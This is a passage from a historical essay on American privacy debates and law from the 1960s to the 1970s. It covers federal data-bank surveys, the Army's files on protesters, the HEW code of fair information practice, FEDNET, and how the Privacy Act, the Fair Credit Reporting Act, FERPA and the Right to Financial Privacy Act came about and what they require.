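Computers had let organizations keep more complete and current records, answer questions about a person faster, and make more use of information they already had. Data-sharing networks that predated computers had expanded dramatically, especially among police forces, credit bureaus and charge card companies. A few large collections would not have been feasible without computers. These changes support Karst's prediction that investigations would get cheaper and faster, even though the rules stayed the same. The same rule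 allowing police departments to share arrest records does more harm when the records travel farther and arrive sooner.

Westin and Baker wrote that the public profoundly misunderstood computerized records and that some of its concerns were "baseless". They blamed managers who had exaggerated what their systems could do, and commentators who had written about police, airline and charge card systems without finding out how they worked. They worried that people who believed organizations had already built total surveillance might give up trying to prevent it.

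This was a fair complaint, and Westin's story about Roger had contributed to the misunderstanding. The story also makes the study more credible, because Westin directed it and was reporting that the future he had imagined for 1975 was not arriving on schedule. But the researchers depended on organizations that would let them in, and none of the 14 profiles covers the kind of military intelligence file that Miller had described the year before. The study also could not show what would have happened if nobody had warned of the danger. Westin and Baker attributed the lack of consolidation to technical and organizational obstacles, which were real, but the warnings had also helped to stop the National Data Center.

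They still thought clear legal limits were urgent because they expected organizations to find it steadily easier and cheaper to share data, though they expected no radical advance in computers during the rest of the 1970s. They also predicted that one or two large systems would come to dominate each field of bank, travel and charge card records, and that investigators would find such systems very inviting. Their proposals, which resembled Miller's, were a right to see and challenge nearly every government file, a public guide to what files existed, explicit rules on sharing, and limits on the use of arrest records in hiring.

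Both sides could use these findings. The U.S. Senate's *Privacy* (1974), a record of joint hearings on five privacy bills, includes the whole report.

### James Rule's comparison

The sociologist James Rule's *Private Lives and Public Surveillance*, published in Britain in 1973, started with how large organizations use personal information to control people they don't know, rather than with computers. Rule compared five systems. Three were British: police records, vehicle and driver licensing, and National Insurance, the state scheme for pensions and benefits. The other two were American consumer credit reporting and the BankAmericard credit card.

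Rule judged each system by how large its files were, how centralized they were, how fast information moved through it, and how many points of contact it had with the people it covered. Armer had also used centralization and speed, but only for payments. Rule could use these criteria to compare a paper system with a computerized one, which most earlier writers had not tried to do. He found that all five systems fell well short of total surveillance but were growing toward it.

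His explanation differed from Miller's. Lenders, police and benefit offices deal with millions of strangers and need some way to tell who has paid, who has broken the law and who qualifies. Many of these people want the loan, license or pension enough to supply the information. By this explanation, organizations would have kept building such systems without computers, only more slowly.

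## Investigations of existing data banks, 1967 to 1974

Public fear of a national data bank faded after the center's defeat. Cohen (1974) observed in *Justice Report/Protection of Citizens' Privacy Becomes Major Federal Concern* that federal data banks kept growing, without anyone discussing policy or setting standards. Westin and Baker had studied only organizations that gave them access. Members of Congress could question the others, and a few began doing so in 1966.

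### The first Senate survey and the credit bureaus

Senator Long's subcommittee began counting the government's files in 1966, while the argument over the center was at its height, and published the results the next year as *Government Dossier*. Even without a center, agencies already held more than three billion records on individuals, or about 15 for every American, and computers could retrieve nearly half of them. The list included 264.5 million criminal histories and 916.4 million profiles on alcoholism and drug addiction. The country had only about 197 million people, so the staff presumably counted entries on forms, and the totals are a poor guide to how many Americans had a file of each kind. The staff also found that most government forms asked for some irrelevant information and that many files had no meaningful rules on confidentiality.

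Members of Congress introduced 15 privacy bills in 1965–66 and 150 in 1969–70, although 70 of the 150 were versions of Jackson Betts's census bill. Gallagher and Horton called for a special House committee on privacy in the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1971). The House rejected the proposal in February 1972, by 216 to 168. Opponents said they shared its goals but that existing committees could do the work, and some objected to the cost and the office space.

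The credit bureaus got more attention. In 1968 Gallagher's and Long's subcommittees both investigated how the bureaus operated, how many files they held and whether outsiders could access them. By then the industry's computers were delivering credit reports within seconds. A person who lost a loan because of a report might never learn that the report existed. HEW's advisory committee later suggested that this was one reason so few people had gone to court over their records. The inquiries helped bring about the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the only major law on record-keeping that Congress passed in those years.

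### The Army's files on protesters

In January 1970 Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, reported in the *Washington Monthly* that the Army was using nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators to watch civilian politics across the country and was entering their reports into computers. Senator Sam Ervin's Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights investigated, and in 1971 former agents told it that the surveillance had gradually spread to virtually every group and person engaged in any kind of political protest.

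Robert Froehlke, an assistant secretary of defense, testified that the Army had started keeping files on civilians in the late 1960s because of racial tension and violent opposition to the war. He conceded that these "crisis-oriented decisions" had been "inappropriate". By 1970 the Army had several hundred thousand of these files, a large proportion of them on computer, and local commands had an unknown number more. The Defense Department adopted rules to limit the practice and destroyed the files. This removed the immediate danger, but the department had written the rules itself and could change them.

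The Army's files were the best evidence so far that the government would keep dossiers on people who had broken no law. They were weaker evidence for Gallagher's prediction that the data center's purpose would change, because the Army had set out to collect political information and relied more on agents in the field than on other agencies' tapes.

### Ervin's hearings and survey

Ervin had told a management association in March 1967 that computers increased the government's ability to collect and use information, and so made it more likely to hurt people. Thousands of citizens then complained to his subcommittee about government computers. He learned of several files by luck. Someone mailed him, in an unmarked envelope, a memorandum in which the Secret Service asked for information on people who made antigovernment remarks or embarrassing statements about officials. Scientists discovered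 HEW's blacklist when prominent colleagues failed to get appointments to its advisory boards.

Senator Sam Ervin's hearings on data banks ran for eleven days in February and March 1971. Administration witnesses mostly defended their systems. Elliot Richardson, the HEW secretary, thought a computer could protect records like "a giant combination safe". William Rehnquist, then an assistant attorney general, explained the legal basis for the Justice Department's files. Arthur Miller also testified, and repeated his call for an independent regulator in an article that October.

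On January 12, 1970, Senator Sam Ervin's staff sent the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) the first of 54 letters to agencies, with 19 questions on what each data bank held, what law authorized it, who could see it and whether the people recorded in it knew about it. The answers took more than four years to arrive and filled thousands of pages.

The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights published the results of its survey of federal data banks in 1974. The agencies reported 858 data banks with 1,245,699,494 records, about six for every American. The smallest was an Air Force security clearance file with ten records, and the largest was the census, with 204 million. Agencies gave no count for 93 of the data banks, so the real total was higher. The reported total is lower than the three billion counted in 1967 because the two staffs counted differently, and nothing suggests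 that the files had shrunk. The staff classified 69% of the data banks as administrative, 16% as statistical and 15% as evaluative, its term for roughly what Westin called intelligence records.

Agencies had put 741 of the 858 data banks (86%) on computers, but that figure is probably too high. The Army reported 385 data banks, 382 of them computerized, and without the Army the share falls to 76%. Three agencies also left out their paper files. The staff noticed that many of the most sensitive dossiers were still on paper, which agrees with Westin and Baker's findings.

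Most of the 382 Army systems were so alike that the staff analyzed only 68 of them in detail, which left 544 data banks. Agencies did not answer every question about each one:

| Question | Data banks with an answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Did a statute authorize it? | 544 | Explicitly, 16%; as a necessary part of a program, 21%; by implication, 45%; no statute cited, 18% |
| Did the agency tell people they were in it? | 469 | Yes, 30%; people should have guessed from their dealings with the agency, 27%; no, 42% |
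| Could people see their own records? | 456 | All of the record, 53%; part of it, 14%; none, about a third |
| Could other agencies get information from it? | 498 | Yes, just over 60%; by direct computer link, 2% |

The lack of explicit legal authority for 84% of the data banks was less serious than it sounds, because Congress does not usually pass a law allowing an agency that runs a pension program to keep a list of pensioners. The 96 data banks for which agencies cited no statute are more worrying, but even these included counts of minority employees that agencies kept under executive orders. Most of the doubtful cases were data banks for which agencies cited a statute that did not explicitly authorize them. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran antipoverty programs, justified ten data banks on subjects such as health and day care by its general mandate to "evaluate poverty". The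 White House replied that the question of legal authority was "not applicable" to three of its files.

Some answers were better than the staff had expected. Two-thirds of the data banks let people see at least part of their records, and the Marines sent personnel a printout every year. After the survey, the White House decided to tell people when they were in its file of possible appointees. But a right to see a file is of little use to someone who doesn't know the file exists, and agencies notified people about hardly any of the intelligence files.

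Agencies shared information widely, mostly without computer links. Only ten data banks had a direct link to another agency's computer, and most of those were law enforcement systems. The rest sent out copies routinely or on request. The Selective Service, which ran the draft, promised registrants confidentiality but gave their data to the State Department, the immigration service and Naval Intelligence, among others. Of the data banks for which agencies named their sources, 71% took at least some information from existing records, so an error in one file could easily end up in several.

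The staff also found at least 29 files that served as blacklists, more than three-quarters of them on computer. They ranged from lists of contractors barred from bidding to the Justice Department's files on "Civil Disobedience". A Defense Department supply agency kept a separate file of accusations that investigators had found to be baseless, and in 1970 it was computerizing the index.

### How the agencies answered

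Ervin wrote that getting information from some agencies was like pulling teeth. Some departments told the subcommittee what they were doing but classified their answers, and one classified the legal authority it was relying on. The Commerce, Defense and Justice departments and the Office of Management and Budget argued that some of their data banks held no "personal" information, though these contained details such as Social Security numbers, salaries, race and histories of drug addiction. The Interior Department refused at least twice to describe its files and eventually acknowledged only its payroll and personnel records. Eight agencies reported no data banks, though they presumably had payroll records.

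The survey was most likely to miss the most secretive files. It includes the FBI's investigative files and those of the Special Service Staff, an IRS intelligence unit, only because the subcommittee heard about them elsewhere and asked again. The count of 858 data banks is therefore a minimum, and the real rates of notice and access were probably lower than the reported ones.

Ervin concluded that Congress should pass a law requiring agencies to report every data bank to Congress and the public, instead of just asking them for the information. History News Network quotes him as saying in 1974 that Congress had to act on new information systems "before they produce widespread abuses". Congress was already too late to do that for the Army's system. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, the committee and Ervin's subcommittee held three days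 of joint hearings in June 1974 on the bill that became the Privacy Act.

### *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*

Much of the thinking behind that bill came from the executive branch. In 1972 Richardson appointed an advisory committee on automated personal data systems. Frances Grommers, a physician at Harvard's School of Public Health, chaired it until January 1973. Willis Ware of RAND, who had described the weak points of shared computers in 1967, then took over. The members included Arthur Miller, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, two state legislators, a union official, and Robert Gallati, who had told Gallagher's subcommittee about New York's criminal records system.

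The panel heard more than 100 witnesses. Most members did not consider the matter urgent at first, and some had expected better access controls to resolve it. Their initial doubts make their report, published in July 1973, more persuasive, since a panel that already agreed with Miller would have been easy to dismiss.

HEW's committee reasoned from three effects of computers. An organization could process far more data. People inside and outside it could get at the data more easily. And the work passed to technicians who seldom met either the people who supplied the information or those who used it. The committee's best illustration was the National Driver Register, a federal list of people whose licenses a state had denied or withdrawn:

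1. Before the register existed, a state had to ask every other state about an applicant, so it asked only about the suspicious ones.
2. With the register, most states found it easier to send in all their applications on tape.
3. The computer found about 5,000 possible matches a day, and clerks reduced these to about 500 probable ones.
4. About three-quarters of the 500 were correct.

The other 125 people a day, or about 31,000 over a year of 250 working days, might have to show that no state had taken away their licenses. Only 375 of the computer's 5,000 matches, or 7.5%, were right. The committee did not object to catching bad drivers, but at least one state made the applicant do all the work of proving the register wrong. Karst had foreseen in 1966 that easy checks would have this effect.

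Another example was HEW's own health system on an Indian reservation in the Southwest. It held about 3,500 characters on each of 14,000 people, nearly three times what the Ruggles committee's inventory could have held per American. The system helped doctors prevent illness, and whenever a patient came in for any reason, it showed them which tests he had missed and should be persuaded to take. The HEW committee doubted that anyone could justify the cost of one national file of dossiers, but thought "it is not necessary to build a giant national data bank" to feel some of the effects of having one.

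The committee did not expect the courts to deal with this. Judges can only decide the cases that people bring, and few people will sue over a record they have never seen or an injury worth little money. A general right to privacy would have been too vague to help. The committee therefore proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice for automated systems, in government and in business, based on five principles:

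1. **No secret systems.** Nobody may keep personal records in a system whose very existence is secret. Organizations would have to publish a description of each system every year. With such notices, Ervin's staff could have looked up much of what took them four years to collect.
2. **Access.** People must be able to find out what a record contains about them and how the organization uses it.
3. **Limits on reuse.** People must be able to prevent information that an organization obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent. The Selective Service would have had to tell registrants about Naval Intelligence in advance or ask them later.
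4. **Correction.** People must be able to correct or amend their records. If the organization disagreed, it would have to note the person's objection and send it out with the disputed data. This could have helped the conscientious objector in Miller's lecture to explain his prison record.
5. **Reliability.** An organization must make sure its records are reliable enough for their intended use and take precautions against misuse. A match in the driver register was a good reason to make a phone call, but not to refuse a license.

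Breaking the code's rules would have brought criminal penalties and lawsuits, including class actions with punitive damages. But the code covered only automated systems, which left out the sensitive dossiers that agencies kept on paper. It had separate rules for administrative and statistical systems but none written for intelligence records like the Army's. Consent was also a weak protection for people who had no real choice, as Karst had pointed out. The committee accepted that people often had to give up some control of their information to get a service, and asked that they have a say in the terms.

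It is not clear what the code would have meant for the center. Under a strict reading of the third principle, the center could not have matched tax returns with Social Security records unless the taxpayers agreed. But the committee accepted that researchers would use administrative records, provided qualified statisticians examined each proposal first.

Robert Marik of the Office of Management and Budget told Cohen that this report, more than the Watergate scandal, explained the government's new interest in privacy. Marik had been a senior official at HEW, so he was hardly neutral. Representative William Moorhead, whose subcommittee was working on privacy bills, thought that his colleagues were reacting to the White House "plumbers" and the misuse of tax records. Both could be right, since the scandal built support for legislation and the report provided proposals for it.

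### The Social Security number

The committee also opposed any standard universal identifier, a single number that every organization would use for the same person, "now or in the foreseeable future". Its supporters had a good technical case, since a single number would have made the center's kind of matching much easier. The committee worried that organizations with an interest in controlling a group of people would all know whenever someone in that group had contact with any of the organizations.

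The Social Security number did not quite meet the committee's definition. Many of the patients on the reservation, for instance, seemed to have more than one. But organizations increasingly treated the number as if it met the definition. The committee wanted people to have a legal right to refuse to give their number unless a federal statute authorized the request. It also wanted to bar organizations that had to collect the number by law from using it for anything else without consent. The Census Bureau had already left the number off the 1970 census form, after a House committee objected to it in 1966.

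The committee supported issuing Social Security numbers to ninth-grade students, who would soon need them for jobs and taxes, as long as schools and students could refuse. It was also willing to reconsider wider use of the number once safeguards against abuse were working. The weakness of this position was that use of the number was spreading every year and the safeguards did not yet exist.

### FEDNET

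Ervin's staff first wrote to the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, in late 1970 and received only a partial answer. When Ervin asked again in 1972, the agency described two programs that "may be of interest". It did not mention a plan for a large computer network, later known as FEDNET, that several agencies would share, starting with the Department of Agriculture.

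The subcommittee's staff accused the agency of hiding a project it was already preparing in mid-1972. *Challenges of Protecting Personal Information in an Expanding Federal Computer Network Environment* (Staats, 1978), a report by the head of Congress's audit office, dates the idea of a government-wide network to August 1973. If that date is right, the agency had less to disclose in 1972 than the staff believed. But it did not mention the network at later congressional hearings either.

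The network was meant to save money. At the time, a computer that cost twice as much could do four to eight times the work, so four agencies that each needed a $1 million computer could have shared one $2 million machine. Congress had encouraged this kind of sharing in the Brooks Act, a 1965 law on buying computers.

Ervin's staff called FEDNET "a reincarnation of the National Data Center". The comparison was only partly fair, because FEDNET was meant to share machines and communication lines rather than to match records. But nobody in 1974 could guarantee that users of one large machine could be kept out of one another's files, and the staff expected the network to have thousands of terminals.

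Vice President Gerald Ford had led a White House committee on privacy since February 1974. In one of his first acts, he persuaded President Nixon to withdraw an order that let the Department of Agriculture see farmers' tax returns for statistical purposes, a use much like those the center's proponents had wanted. On May 8 his aide Philip Buchen put FEDNET's cost at $180 million and urged him to take a strong stand. The next day Ford (1974) told a computer conference in Chicago that the network would let GSA obtain personal information from many departments' files. He pointed out that engineers design a nuclear reactor's safeguards before they build it, and that the government requires a statement of its environmental effects. He wanted "a comparable privacy impact statement" before anyone approved a network like FEDNET.

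GSA canceled the communications network and its own computer centers that July. Cohen links the decision to Ford's criticism, while Staats emphasizes the alarm in Congress, whose members had not known the size of the project. The timing fits both explanations. The Department of Agriculture kept trying to buy its share of the computers for another 15 months. In June 1975 Staats's auditors reported that it had not properly determined its needs, including those for security and privacy. Congress then limited the money the department could spend, and the department gave up in October 1975.

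## The privacy statutes of 1970 to 1978

The four main laws on personal records that Congress passed in these years cover different organizations. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. The Privacy Act of 1974 covers federal agencies, and the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of the same year covers schools that take federal money. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 limits how federal agencies get records from banks. HEW's advisory committee had wanted one code for government and business, but each of these laws has its own rules and means of enforcement.

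### Credit reports

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a credit bureau may sell a report on someone only for certain purposes, mainly decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and government licenses. A company that turns a person down because of a report must tell the person so and name the bureau. The person can then find out what is in the file, apart from medical information, although the 1970 law did not entitle anyone to a copy. If the person disputes an entry, the bureau must reinvestigate it and delete anything it cannot verify.

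Bureaus also had to leave most unfavorable information out of their reports after seven years, and bankruptcies after 14. This gave people some of the fresh start that Vance Packard had wanted to protect. But the limits did not apply to loans of $50,000 or more, or to jobs paying at least $20,000, so bureaus could keep reporting a senior manager's old debts indefinitely for those purposes.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces most of the law. Consumers can sue a careless bureau for their losses and win punitive damages if it broke the law on purpose. In return, Congress barred most suits for defamation or invasion of privacy over what bureaus report, unless someone acted with malice. Karst had complained in 1966 that the courts excused investigators who passed on false information in good faith. The act kept that protection but gave people a way to correct their files.

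The Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights counted 342 privacy bills introduced in Congress between 1965 and 1972. Only two major laws came out of them, this law and one that limited wiretapping.

### Bargaining over the Privacy Act

Senator Ervin's 1974 bill, S. 3418, originally covered every organization, public or private, that kept a system of personal information. A federal privacy board would have investigated violations and ordered organizations to stop them, much as Arthur Miller had been urging since 1971. The Senate Committee on Government Operations, which Ervin chaired, cut the bill back before reporting it in September. Its version applied mainly to federal agencies and replaced the board with a five-member commission. The commission could inspect agencies' files, issue subpoenas and examine plans for new data banks, but it could not order agencies to stop violations.

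Some supporters of privacy laws joined businesses in opposing the broad version. Alan Westin thought it impractical and dangerous to regulate "tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind". Elliot Richardson, who had commissioned the HEW report, told the committee that Congress had not yet gathered enough evidence on private files. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that private records could do as much harm as public ones, and pointed out that the five largest credit reporting companies had files on 54 million people. The committee left the question for the new commission to study.

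Westin was much less patient about government systems. He warned that if Congress waited beyond 1975, agencies would build large data systems that would be extremely expensive to change. The public might then have to choose between interrupting vital services and going without new rights. This practical argument for acting early did not depend on predicting a particular abuse.

The House bill, H.R. 16373, had no commission at all. The House passed it on November 21 by 352 to 1, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 1013* (1974). With the session about to end, the two chambers did not hold a formal conference to settle their differences. Committee staffs wrote the final text, which Congress passed "in great haste", as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974* puts it. Ervin and Representative Moorhead each put a staff analysis of the compromise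 into the Congressional Record, and *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* notes that their two copies differ. The main bargains were:

| Issue | Senate bill | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A permanent commission to investigate agencies and examine planned systems | None | A seven-member commission to study the issues for two years |
| Sharing without consent | Tight limits on transfers between agencies | Allowed for any "routine use" the agency had published | As in the House bill, but the use must be compatible with the original purpose |
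| Reasons for keeping information | Only a purpose set by statute | No limit | A purpose set by statute or by the President's executive order |
| When an agency owes damages | If it was negligent | If it acted willfully, arbitrarily or capriciously | If it acted willfully or intentionally |
| What a court can order | Whatever is needed to enforce any right in the bill | Release of a person's record | Release or correction of a person's record |

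The House side got most of what it wanted on oversight. In the House Committee on Government Operations' report on the House bill, *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974), Representative Bella Abzug of New York and nine colleagues argued that agencies would never enforce the law aggressively against themselves, because doing so would cost them money and interfere with their main work. Other members preferred to wait and see how agencies behaved. The final act assigned supervision of agencies to the Office of Management and Budget, the successor to the bureau that had planned the National Data Center. Ervin's committee had considered putting a privacy unit there but decided that it could not reach its full potential in that office.

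The White House objected even to the weakened commission. In *S. 3418*, a memorandum to President Ford, Cole (1974) called the compromise an "opportunity lost" because the House bill had been "far preferable". He reported that no agency had ever been enthusiastic about the legislation, and that most had muted their objections because they expected Ford to sign it for political reasons. Ford did sign it, and in *Statement on Signing the Privacy Act of 1974*, Ford (1975) said he had wanted to set "the Federal house in order" before prescribing remedies for the states and business.

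### What the Privacy Act requires

The Privacy Act of 1974 applies to a "system of records", which the U.S. Code defines as a group of records from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name, number or other identifier. If an agency files complaint letters by the writer's name, the act covers them. If it files the same letters by date and never searches them by name, most of the act does not apply, even though every letter has a name on it. This distinction made some sense for paper records, because it was hard to find a person in a file with no index of names. A computer can search any file for a name, but the definition still depends mainly on whether the staff do so. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a 2026 reform proposal from the Office of Congresswoman Trahan, argues that Congress designed the law around the file cabinet.

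The Privacy Act of 1974 protects only citizens and permanent residents. An agency must publish a notice of each record system in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily bulletin, describing the kinds of people and information it covers and how the agency uses it. An official who willfully keeps a system without publishing this notice commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $5,000. Agencies may keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a lawful purpose, and should get it from the person concerned where practical. When they ask people for information, they must explain whether an answer is mandatory and how they will use it.

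The Office of Management and Budget estimated that complying with the House bill would cost $200 million to $300 million a year, plus $100 million to start. It called the figures very rough, partly because nobody knew how many systems the government had. It also expected some agencies to build new systems of their own if borrowing each other's data became harder.

An agency may not disclose a record without the person's written consent. The House Committee on Government Operations thought this might be the most important provision in its bill. The final act has 11 exceptions. Four of them cover requests from Congress and its auditors, court orders, and records that the Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release. The others allow disclosure:

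- to employees of the same agency who need the record for their work;
- for a routine use;
- to the Census Bureau for its surveys;
- for statistics, if the record does not identify anyone;
- to the National Archives;
- to a law enforcement agency whose head asks for it in writing;
- in an emergency affecting someone's health or safety.

(Congress and its auditors count as two exceptions.)

The routine use exception matters most because agencies write their own lists of routine uses. The law defines a routine use of a record as one "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". Congressional staff wrote in the Congressional Record that they hoped this would make each agency "think out in advance what uses it will make of information". But they also wrote that Congress did not want to burden ordinary transfers, such as those the Treasury needed to write paychecks. The House committee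 foresaw that agencies might hide unusual transfers under the routine label and promised to watch for them, which left the main check on the exception to a committee with many other duties.

The Central Intelligence Agency and criminal law enforcement agencies can exempt their systems from most of the Privacy Act, including the right to see one's own file. Other agencies can exempt narrower categories, such as classified material, investigative files and some employment tests. No exemption is automatic, according to a White House fact sheet (1975), and agencies must publish a notice even for exempt systems. So a person can learn that the FBI has a certain kind of file but may not be able to find out whether he is in it.

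Exempt systems must still follow the rules on disclosure and the limit on recording how people exercise First Amendment rights, such as speech and religion. No agency may keep such a record unless a statute or the person allows it or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. Congress plainly had the Army's files on protesters in mind. But the Army had justified those files as preparation for civil disturbances, so the limit's strength depends heavily on how broadly officials read "law enforcement".

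### One disclosure, step by step

Suppose that in late 1975 the IRS sends a state tax department a copy of its records on the state's residents. One of them, a citizen, earned $10,000 and reported that amount to both the IRS and the state, but an IRS clerk typed $19,000.

1. The IRS looks up returns by Social Security number, so they are in a system of records and the act applies.
2. The taxpayer has not given her consent. The IRS therefore relies on routine use.
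3. The IRS must have published this use in advance and given the public 30 days to comment. The use must also be compatible with the reason it collected the returns. An explanation in the Congressional Record accepts that it is, because states use the federal returns to check whether people reported the same income to both governments.
4. The state department is not subject to the act. Before sending the record, the IRS must therefore make a reasonable effort to see that it is accurate, complete, timely and relevant. With a whole state's returns to send, nobody is likely to notice one wrong figure.
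5. The IRS logs the date, nature and purpose of the disclosure and who received it. It must keep the log for at least five years.
6. The state concludes that she hid $9,000 and, at a tax rate of 5%, bills her for $450.
7. She asks the IRS for her record and the log. She does not need to give a reason, as ACUS's *Privacy Act*, a federal guide to the law, points out. She finds the mistake and asks for a correction.
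8. The IRS has ten working days to acknowledge her request. If it refuses to make the change, she can ask a senior official to review the decision, normally within 30 working days, and then take the matter to a court that decides it afresh.
9. Once the IRS corrects the record, it must tell the state, which it can identify from the log.

The procedure works only after she has received a bill. The notice in step 3 was public, but few taxpayers read the *Federal Register*. If the state had used the wrong figure in a way she never saw, such as to choose whom to audit, she would have had no reason to ask.

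She also would not get any money, because a typing mistake is neither willful nor intentional. The staff analysis described the "willful or intentional" standard as "only somewhat greater than gross negligence". Under the Senate's version she could have argued that the IRS was negligent. Even if she had learned of the transfer in time, she could not have asked a court to stop it, because the act lets courts order an agency only to release or correct a record.

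Even people who can prove willful conduct have trouble recovering damages. The act sets a minimum award of $1,000, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that they must first prove actual damages, and in 2012 that emotional distress does not count as actual damages. Abzug's group predicted in 1974 that actual damages would usually be difficult to prove, and wanted courts to be able to award punitive damages as well.

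(Congress soon took tax returns out of this arrangement. The Tax Reform Act of 1976 made them confidential unless the tax code itself allows a disclosure.)

### Limits on the Social Security number

Ervin's original bill would have stopped both government and business from demanding a Social Security number unless federal law required it. Federal departments, banks and state computer managers all objected to the cost of changing their systems. The committee had no independent estimate of that cost, and it removed the restriction by a vote of 8 to 1, although it described the use of Social Security numbers as one of the most serious privacy concerns in the nation.

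Congress put a weaker version into the final act. Under section 7, which the Social Security Administration's *Privacy Act of 1974* (1974) reprints, federal, state and local agencies may not deny people a legal right or benefit for refusing to give their Social Security number. Agencies must also explain whether giving the number is mandatory and how they will use it. The section does not cover businesses. It exempts disclosures that a federal statute requires. It also exempts systems that already required the number before 1975, so agencies that had adopted it early could keep demanding it.

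The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Number* concludes that these exceptions and later statutes left only minimal restrictions on government use of the number. The case fits Westin's warning about delay. The HEW committee had wanted to restrict the number before organizations came to depend on it, but by 1974 so many depended on it that Congress would not pay for the change.

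### Student records

Senator James Buckley of New York introduced the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) as an amendment to an education bill. It became law in August 1974, four months before the Privacy Act. It lets parents see their children's school records and ask for a hearing to correct them. These rights pass to students when they turn 18 or go to college. Schools generally need written consent to release records, but not to share them with their own staff or with a student's new school when the student transfers.

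If the law had existed in the 1950s, Melinda's parents could have found and challenged the teacher's comment about her mother. The law also applied to the letters of evaluation that Charles Reich had described to Gallagher's subcommittee. This alarmed colleges because professors had written the letters in confidence. Congress amended the law that December so that students could not see confidential letters written before 1975 and could waive their right to see later ones. In *Amendments to the Buckley Amendments*, a memorandum from the staff of the White House privacy committee, Metz (1974) recommended that Ford approve the changes.

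The only penalty in the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 is the loss of federal education money. Officials are reluctant to impose such a severe penalty, and it does nothing for the student concerned. In 2002 the Supreme Court confirmed that students cannot sue under the act.

### Bank records

*United States v. Miller* (1976) involved a Georgia man suspected of running an illegal whiskey still. Federal agents served grand jury subpoenas on his two banks, which turned over copies of his checks and deposit slips without telling him. The Supreme Court held, 7 to 2, that he had no constitutional privacy right in these papers because they were the banks' business records and a depositor takes the risk that a bank will give his information to the government.

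Bank customers had little choice about having their records kept, since few people could manage without an account and federal law required banks to keep copies of their checks. That law, the Bank Secrecy Act, was part of the same 1970 statute as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so Congress gave people rights over their credit records while ordering banks to build up other financial records about them.

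The Right to Financial Privacy Act gave bank customers some of the protection that the Court had not found in the Constitution. A federal agency that wants a person's bank records usually needs consent, a subpoena or summons, a search warrant, or a formal written request. In most cases it must notify the customer, who then has 10 days, or 14 if the notice came by mail, to ask a court to block the request. A judge can allow the agency to delay the notice, for instance when notice might lead someone to destroy evidence. An agency or bank that breaks the rules owes the customer $100 plus any damages, and more if it acted willfully.

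The law is also stricter than the Privacy Act about sharing. An agency that passes bank records to another agency must certify in writing that they are relevant to a legitimate inquiry by the receiving agency, and it generally has to tell the customer. The law does not cover state and local police. Most of its rules also do not apply to grand jury subpoenas, so it would have done little for the man whose case prompted it.

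### How much came from the data center debate

There is good evidence that the center debate led to the Privacy Act. Ervin's staff dated the controversy over federal data banks to the proposal for the center, and the House committee listed Gallagher's hearings among the origins of its bill. Many of the same people were involved in both. Gallagher had left Congress, but the other two members of his 1966 panel took part. Benjamin Rosenthal signed Abzug's criticisms of the House bill, and Frank Horton supplied the Senate hearings with material on agencies' mailing lists. Barry Goldwater, who had attacked the center in 1966, introduced a privacy bill. Arthur Miller testified again. Westin was a consultant to Ervin's committee, and Ervin thanked him on the Senate floor for helping to reconcile the two bills.

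Some of the arguments also carried over. The Senate Committee on Government Operations warned against "formal or de facto national data banks" and objected to a common number for everyone because such a bank would need one. The final act required agencies to notify Congress before they set up or significantly changed a system. This rule would have addressed a complaint from 1966, when members learned that the Budget Bureau might start collecting tapes without asking them.

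Most of the details of the Privacy Act of 1974 came from outside the data center debate. The basic rights to see and correct records came from HEW's committee. The rule restricting records of First Amendment activities was a response to the Army's files on civilians. The requirement to remove identities from records shared for statistics would have been a serious obstacle to the center, but the example the House committee gave was President Nixon's 1973 order opening some 3 million farmers' tax returns to the Department of Agriculture. The act made an exception for the Census Bureau, so the economists could still have had their matched files if they had been willing to put the center there.

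Watergate best explains the timing of the Privacy Act. A House subcommittee held hearings on a forerunner of the bill in June 1972, but it went no further. Moorhead introduced the new version on August 12, 1974, three days after Nixon resigned, and Ford promised Congress "hot pursuit of tough laws" against invasions of privacy the same day. A witness for the American Civil Liberties Union called Watergate "the symbolic catalyst" of the new interest in privacy. The HEW report had also come out between the two bills, so the scandal was not the only change. History News Network's *America's Privacy Policy* argues that the law was not mainly a reaction to Nixon. The years of earlier work support this, but they had not produced a general law on government records before Watergate.

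It is harder to know what would have happened if nobody had proposed the center. Gallagher's subcommittee was already investigating privacy before the proposal reached Congress, and the historian Sarah Igo, as summarized by History News Network, thinks the center mainly gave people a focus for unease they already felt. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970 and Sweden passed a national one in 1973, both without a similar fight over a center, though Europeans had followed the American debate. The United States would probably have had some law on government records anyway. The debate gave Congress several years' head start in finding experts and learning the subject, so members had something to pass when Watergate made them want to act.

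The warning about "de facto national data banks" had less effect than the Senate committee intended. The committee had wanted a permanent commission to examine agencies' plans before they built new systems, but the staff compromise removed the commission. The warning appears only in the committee's report on the earlier bill, and the U.S. Department of Justice considers such reports of limited use in interpreting the law that Congress passed.

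## Computer matching between agencies, 1975 to 2000

Computer matching means comparing two files by computer to find people who appear in both. Agencies did not need a data center to do this, because they could send each other tapes. The economists of 1965 had wanted to join files in much the same way, but they would have kept only the averages, while a benefit agency wanted the names.

### The study commission's verdict

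In 1974 Congress had settled for a temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission instead of a permanent regulator. In its July 1977 report, *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, the commission called the Privacy Act "a large step forward" but thought the public had gained less from it than most people supposed. It judged agencies' compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary" and complained that agencies had used the law's flexibility to go against its spirit. It also thought the act ignored or barely touched some important questions about records.

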